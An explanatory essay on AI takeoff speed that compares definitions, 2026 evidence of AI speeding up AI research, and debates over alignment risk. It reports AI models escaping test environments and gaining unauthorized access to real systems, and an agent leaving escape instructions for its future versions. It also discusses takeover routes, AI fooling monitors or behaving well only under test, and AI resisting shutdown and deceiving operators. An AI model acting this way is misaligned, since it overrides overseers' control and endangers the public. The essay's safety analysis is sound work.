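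Real work seems to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of how long a task AI can complete, based on benchmark scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If this gap stayed the same, AI's performance on real work would be about 18 months behind its benchmark performance, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

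These weaknesses make it hard to argue that Bostrom's interval has begun. An interval like Davidson's, which starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, may already have begun, but none of these measures weights tasks by their share of the economy.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The strongest public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold speed-up described earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

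METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which covers unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could support a different explanation, in which progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check how METR chose between these explanations, or why it gave AI most of the credit.

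If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speedup by splitting progress into two sources, more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

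Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to √(labor × compute). Without extra compute, labor must then increase by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of it is due to AI, which requires four to nine times as much labor. She raises this to about ten times, as if Anthropic's researchers each did ten days' work per day, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

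This calculation depends heavily on how easily labor can replace compute. Cotra's formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, but one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates was close to zero. At 0.5, as in the earlier example, even unlimited labor could at most double the pace. Either labor replaces compute more easily than that, or AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment, or progress has sped up by less than METR thinks.

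Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

Code output is another possible measure, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, has used its growth at Anthropic to estimate the speed-up. One objection in the discussion of his post is that when code takes less effort to produce, teams write more to test more ideas, so output can grow much faster than useful results.

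Experiments avoid some of these problems. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that the newer model helps more, but the study had no group working without AI and covered a single task with an easily measured result.

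### The 2021 expectations

In their 2021 debate, Christiano expected AI to attract hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars of investment and to gradually automate its own research before the end of takeoff. Yudkowsky called the trillion-dollar scenario "pretty darn prohibited" under his model.

Christiano was right about investment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that yearly capital spending by five large technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would bring the two-year total to well over $1 trillion. The paper estimates that the data centers now planned in the United States will require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. Not all of the five companies' spending is for AI, and little of it is for research in the narrow sense,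 but the total is so large that these distinctions do little to support Yudkowsky's position.

The spending has also grown fairly steadily. The five companies' total is roughly doubling in 2026, which is fast but far less than the tenfold jump that Christiano said would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano's expectation that AI would gradually take over its own research also looks right so far. Coding assistants improved in stages, and AI now speeds up research but has not replaced researchers. The speedup has still surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

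World growth has also stayed on trend, as Yudkowsky predicted, but this is weak evidence for his view because Christiano did not expect rapid growth by 2026 either. Christiano considered the 2030s the most likely decade for transformative AI. Yudkowsky also expected research prototypes to be well ahead of commercial products. Anthropic's unreleased models fit that expectation, though keeping a somewhat better model for internal use is very different from having a secret AI that could end the world.

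Nobody has yet been able to test the central disagreement, which is whether world output will double over four years before it doubles in one, or whether an AI will become able to take over while the economy still looks normal.

Christiano could be right about AI research and still see a fast takeoff by his own definition. If Anthropic reached the first doubling of research speed in October 2026, the schedule he suggested in 2021 would put the next two in April and July 2027 and the rest by October, leaving world output almost no time to grow in response.

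### Forecasts and the calendar

Some forecasters expect AI research to move that quickly. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme extrapolation by Todd, in which Anthropic's Claude models lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations are based on one company's internal data.

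Forecasts of economic growth are far more cautious. The IMF's forecast of 3.4% growth in 2027 and Cotra's extrapolation could both be correct. The longer-range forecasts described earlier, from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists and from Moll and Imas, also suggest that growth above 10% a year is unlikely.

Investors seem to expect larger economic effects than have been measured so far. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the largest technology companies are now spending so much that they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. They use this spending to estimate how large a productivity boom the companies are preparing for. The estimate reflects investors' expectations, which could be wrong.

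The Metaculus forecast of a 57% chance that the four-year doubling will come first was made in 2025, before METR's assessment and most of the growth in AI revenue, so it may be out of date. It is unclear whether the new evidence should raise or lower the forecast, because higher revenue makes an early economic boom more likely, but faster AI research leaves less time for one.

If the first one-year doubling begins at the start of 2032, takeoff will be slow only if output at least doubles between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032, so growth measured so far would not count. Output would have to grow an average of 19% a year from 2028 through 2031. If it grew only 3.4% in 2028, it would have to average 25% a year over the next three years. Statisticians would therefore produce the first informative figures in early 2029, when they estimate growth for 2028.

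For the world economy to grow 19% in 2028, AI would have to add roughly 15% to world output that year. If AI revenue kept growing 4.7-fold a year from 0.1% of the world economy in August 2026, it would reach only about 4% by the end of 2028. For a slow takeoff to happen on this schedule, AI would have to add much more to output than it earns in revenue, or growth in the following years would have to be well above 19%.

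## What each definition can settle about alignment risk

World growth figures may not show whether takeoff is slow until 2029 or later, and by then people could have lost their chance to make AI safe. This is Kokotajlo's main objection to the output definition. He thinks people should care most about this point of no return, which may come years before growth accelerates.

### The point of no return

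Kokotajlo expects people to lose influence gradually, rather than on a single day. They might lose most of it when developers deploy a misaligned AI, when they finish training it, or years earlier if weaker systems have already sent things off course. His argument that this could happen before growth accelerates has three premises:

- Better AI is the only thing likely to speed up world growth much over the next twenty years or so. Growth will therefore accelerate only after AI gains certain abilities, and after some delay.
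- The point of no return will also follow certain AI abilities after some delay.
- The abilities may differ in the two cases, and so may the delays.

Suppose AI becomes able to transform the economy in 2030 and able to take control in 2031. If the economic effects take four years and a takeover takes one, people lose control in 2032 and growth accelerates in 2034. If the economic effects take only six months, growth accelerates first. Kokotajlo accepts that either order is possible, so growth is an unreliable sign of the point of no return. He thinks the point of no return will probably come first, but that depends on how it might happen.

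An AI could win a political or military struggle before it could transform the economy. A single AI that costs $1 million a day might be the power behind a political faction, whereas companies won't replace many workers until AI costs less than the workers do. Takeovers can also be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many products take to dominate a market.

Other routes involve people misusing AI or ignoring its dangers. Leaders who dismiss the risk might use persuasive AI to win the argument about it, or AI propaganda might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safeguards. Superpowers in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market, so it never raised output. Kokotajlo adds that dozens of groups could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could noticeably speed up world growth. This comparison has less to do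 with alignment risk, since such a catastrophe needn't involve misaligned AI.

Kokotajlo also argues that if the important abilities all arrive together, AI will probably jump from doing little to doing everything, and output will react too late to be useful. If they arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come before or after the economically useful ones. The first argument doesn't account for Christiano's view that the important abilities could improve together but gradually, which would give the economy time to change first.

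Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 people outside Europe had largely lost the ability to change who would dominate the world. Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to 1.5 to 15 years.

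The precedent is a single case, so it shows that a shift in power can come before a shift in growth, but not that it usually does. Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily, partly because it's unclear what the historical equivalent of an alignment failure would be. He also took seriously an objection Christiano made to the precedent.

### Kokotajlo's five conditions

Kokotajlo would replace the output definition with one based on the five conditions behind his two scenarios. They are warning shots (smaller failures that people can learn from), heterogeneity (AI systems that aren't all adjusted copies of one model), risk awareness, multipolarity (many projects sharing in the progress) and craziness (fast changes that upset earlier expectations about strategy). He would call a takeoff slower the more of these conditions hold in the period before the first potential point of no return.

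These conditions are closer to what people want to know than a doubling time is, but they are much harder to apply. Nobody can identify the period with certainty until it has ended. The conditions can also conflict, since a crazier world might make it harder to learn from warning shots.

One argument for using world output is that it is concrete and easy to measure, but Kokotajlo would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one. He also thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, suggests more direct signs that companies could monitor, such as the pace of software progress, tests of whether AI can do difficult research alone, and experiments on how much it helps staff. These could change long before output does, though outsiders would depend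 on companies to publish them.

Another objection is that AI has many more economic uses than ways to cause a catastrophe, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that a few useful products would not be enough to accelerate world growth, which he defines as raising it to around 9% a year or more. AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and by then it would probably be capable enough for at least one route to the point of no return. The 30% is only a guess, but he is right that the number of useful products matters less than their scale.

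Christiano expects companies to deploy AI products before much better ones exist, which is a stronger objection. AI revenue is still too small a share of the world economy to test whether he is right.

Output may be more useful for setting an upper limit on when the point of no return comes. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that an AI controlling more than half of world output could probably take over by force, without any special talent for persuasion. The point of no return would therefore come no later than when an AI controls that much output, and possibly much earlier.

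### Time to notice and fix failures

The table shows what someone could reasonably infer from a slow takeoff under each definition.

| Question | Slow by Christiano's criterion | Slow by Bostrom's definition | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do people have to fix failures? | Perhaps a few years of unusual growth | Decades after human-level AI | Whether the point of no return has already passed |
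| Do smaller failures come first? | Probably, if weaker AI is in wide use | Probably, while AI is near human level | Whether AI hides its faults |
| Do governments and the public worry in time? | They have seen the economy change | They have lived with human-level AI | Whether they respond well |
| Do many projects share power? | Little evidence | Rivals have time to catch up | Who controls the best AI |
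| Do safety methods work on stronger AI? | People have commercial experience with weaker AI | People can test methods in many small steps | Whether the final step is different |
| Is alignment hard? | No evidence | No evidence | The whole question |

A slow takeoff under Christiano's criterion may give less warning than "four years" suggests. In his simple model, takeoff is slow if AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, and the first full year of growth above 9% ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. If AI output grows fourfold a year, takeoff is fast, and the first full year of growth above 9% ends one year before the doubling begins. In this model, a slow takeoff therefore gives only about one more year of warning than a fast one.

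Bostrom's definition is more informative about time, but only if the danger comes between human-level AI and superintelligence. If a human-level AI can persuade officials to drop their safeguards within weeks, as in case D, having years left before superintelligence doesn't help much.

People can also get more or less alignment work done in the same amount of time. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much alignment work people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI tools made every researcher 100 times as productive, they could do nearly two years' worth of work at the old pace in one week. But as one reader objected, nobody knows how much work alignment requires, so two years' worth could be plenty or nowhere near enough.

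### Smaller failures and the warnings of 2026

Both kinds of slow takeoff make smaller failures more likely, but those failures may not resemble the final one. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. A clear disaster would probably involve an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say that AI needs to be smarter to spot such tricks.

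Serious warnings came in 2026 while the world economy grew at its usual rate. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that involved a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

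The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause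 the training run or test. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on biological threats.

People can therefore get warnings, and companies can act on them, without any acceleration in world output. The warnings also came before there was good evidence that AI had reached human level, so Bostrom's interval had probably not begun either. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful warnings, which now looks less likely. *Warning shots* (2026) adds that concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of the year, without a catastrophe to prompt it.

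The responses may still have been inadequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction, in his and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, that even if one developer saw the danger and backed off, another would go ahead. Companies can also miss warnings. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic missed a fourth incident when it first searched 141,000 test transcripts. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. OpenAI reportedly had several "red flags" before the July breach. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites a letter from state attorneys general about one of them, an AI agent that had left future versions of itself instructions for escaping.

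Whether an incident counts as a warning also depends on who interprets it. The writer Gwern, quoted in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact", because other people may see only a minor, easily fixed bug. Someone worried about alignment might see the Claude incidents as evidence that AI will break into real systems to complete a task, while someone else might blame the configuration error.

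*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions a warning must meet to produce effective action. For example, it must happen early enough, surprise people and have a strong emotional impact. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and they need a suitable policy ready. The 2026 incidents did well on blame, since the companies themselves identified their models as responsible. They did less well on emotional impact, because nothing followed them comparable to the fuel shortages that the 2021 Colonial Pipeline cyberattack caused across the southeastern United States. Many people may also conclude that they need better AI to defend against cyberattacks, and so support faster development.

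Even a huge shock might not lead to good policy. Yudkowsky gives the example of Covid, when rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories for everyone else once they had most of the doses they needed. The supplement to his book adds that researchers have continued risky experiments on viruses, even though scientists still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. These are fair reasons for doubt. But the supplement was written in 2025, and its description of the response to AI warnings as a "collective shrug" was no longer accurate by late 2026.

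### Whether slow takeoff is safer

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because people would have time to cooperate and solve alignment. A slow takeoff has other advantages. If weaker AI is valuable but unreliable, companies have a commercial reason to make it do what customers want, so many more people will work on problems related to alignment. Engineers who improve AI in small steps are more likely to notice a fault before it becomes dangerous. Governments also have more time to notice a reckless project and stop it.

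The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that people could learn a lot from several years with roughly human-level AI. They could study when such systems become misaligned, and use them to do alignment research and guard against more powerful AI. The systems might be misaligned, but Shlegeris thinks people could probably control them.

A slow takeoff could mean more competing systems. If the first superintelligence is aligned and appears suddenly, it only has to stop people from building a misaligned one. In a slower takeoff, it may have to compete with misaligned systems that companies have already deployed, while obeying safety rules that those systems ignore. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that a fast takeoff might also help by giving whoever builds the first powerful AI complete control over the process. A careful developer could get everything right without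 persuading governments, though a careless one would face no outside check.

Competition between AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people. European empires fought each other while conquering other parts of the world, and Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AIs could likewise share an interest in silencing people who call for safeguards.

A slow takeoff also gives people time to become complacent. Few people check their calculator's arithmetic, and they might stop checking AI for the same reason. Once an economy depends on AI, turning it off becomes expensive. If developers take 20 small steps, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is still about 33%. Smaller steps help only if people learn enough from each one to make the next safer.

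If weaker AI rapidly transforms the economy first, laws and organizations designed for today's world may be outdated by the time more powerful AI arrives. This problem is worst in a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's criterion but lasts only a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should prepare for a disorienting range of developments, not just misaligned AI.

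On balance, more time is probably helpful, and an extra year with AI that is close to dangerous but can't yet take over is worth more than an extra year with much weaker AI. Neither definition captures this difference well, because Christiano's criterion measures economic growth and Bostrom's interval may begin after AI has already become dangerous.

### Whether safety methods carry over

Yudkowsky denies that gradual progress removes the central difficulty. He compares developing AI to raising a dragon. Its owners can practice on the young dragon, but eventually it becomes strong enough to burn down the city, and what they learned earlier then has to work the first time. This is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, and raising a hundred dragons instead of one doesn't help.

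Shlegeris agrees that people can't rule out failure at that point, but he sees no strong reason to think it likely. He distinguishes the level of ability at which AI starts trying to take over from the level at which it could succeed. If AI starts trying long before it could succeed, people can study the problem and test solutions. If it doesn't start trying until it is far better than people at everything, people will first have very capable AI that isn't working against them and can help with alignment. The most dangerous case is when the two levels are close together.

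Takeoff speed affects how long people have between the level at which AI starts trying to take over and the level at which it can succeed. Suppose the second level requires ten times as much effective compute as the first. People then have about 17 months if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and six months if it grows a hundredfold a year.

Yudkowsky expects too many things to change at once. In one illustration, 24 things change between AI that is too weak to take over and AI that is strong enough. People notice early signs of 12 of the changes and foresee another six, but they miss the other six. A third of their safety methods then fail, and everyone dies.

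That conclusion depends on whether every method has to work. Suppose developers use five methods, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working. There is only a 13% chance that all five work, but a 99.6% chance that at least one does. If any one method is enough to catch a dangerous AI, the developers are fairly safe. The weak point in this reply is the assumption of independence, because an AI clever enough to fool one monitor may fool the others in the same way. It might also behave well in every test because it can tell that it has no real opportunity to take over.

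### The sharp left turn

Even if people knew exactly how long takeoff would last, they wouldn't know whether an AI's good behavior would survive as its abilities spread. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that at some point an AI will become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He expects its alignment to fail at the same time, and calls this a "sharp left turn".

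His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to spread their genes. When people became intelligent enough to understand evolution, they invented condoms and kept enjoying good food instead of adopting its "goal".

Soares thinks ability spreads more easily than alignment because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and an AI can use those lessons in other fields. But an AI can think accurately in pursuit of almost any goal, so nothing similar pulls it towards the goals its developers intended. Its new abilities may also undermine its earlier training, because it can now work out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goals.

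He imagines a company that trains AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions, lets its operators remove it from games and gives good answers to moral questions, so the company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread to new fields, and it starts to resist shutdown and deceive its operators.

A sharp left turn and a fast takeoff can each happen without the other. Suppose an AI suddenly becomes good at dozens of new fields in 2035 and its alignment fails, but a shortage of computing power delays superintelligence until 2050. Takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definition, and it could also be slow by Christiano's criterion if the AI's owners put it to work throughout the economy. Or an AI might go from human level to superintelligence in a week while keeping the goals its developers gave it. That is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition, without the failure Soares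 fears. Soares also says he isn't talking about recursive self-improvement, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

Some people argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than ability. Steven Byrnes reviews both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI will act on its own and how closely people will supervise it. He ends up mostly pessimistic. If he is right about the source of the disagreement, it would help to know how companies plan to use their AI, which neither definition covers.

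The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects AI to do better on many measures of alignment before the turn, so he doesn't find good results reassuring. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence or AI passing certain ability thresholds without a turn could change his mind, but he can't specify the thresholds. He admits that people who are skeptical now may remain so until it's too late.

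### High risk or manageable risk at any speed

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In their book, they argue that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals because they grow it through training rather than designing it. They say that almost any goal would give a superintelligence reason to gather resources and remove threats, including people, and that people can't learn from a failure that kills them.

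Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), argues that this case depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely defends. She thinks people will have more than one chance to get alignment right if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but she wasn't persuaded.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* defends Yudkowsky by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Experience building spacecraft would help people deflect it, but they would still have only one chance. Present alignment work could likewise be useful without being sufficient. In the book's takeover story, the AI can't improve itself much until after people have lost control, which further suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a fast takeoff is necessary.

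This is a good answer to Collier's claim about having several chances, but it doesn't show that disaster is almost certain. Many satellites work the first time, even though engineers can't fully reproduce the conditions of space on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain disaster also depends on their claims about how hard alignment is, and knowing the takeoff speed is little help in judging those claims.

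In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% to 10%, depending on what one counts. He expects a massive acceleration, so his estimate doesn't rely on a slow takeoff. His best guess is that fully automated AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger acceleration. He favors many measures that each help somewhat, including technical research, government monitoring of computing power and ways to slow the acceleration. He asks how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident that all of these would be insufficient, even with help from near-human AI.

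Takeoff speed matters most to people who think the risk is neither very low nor very high. One participant in the debate with Yudkowsky thought that having near-human AI for three years before superintelligence would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. That would lower a 60% risk by about 40 percentage points, but a 6% risk by only about four. Someone who thought alignment would fail 95% of the time in a fast takeoff and 90% of the time in a slow one would also have little reason to care about takeoff speed.
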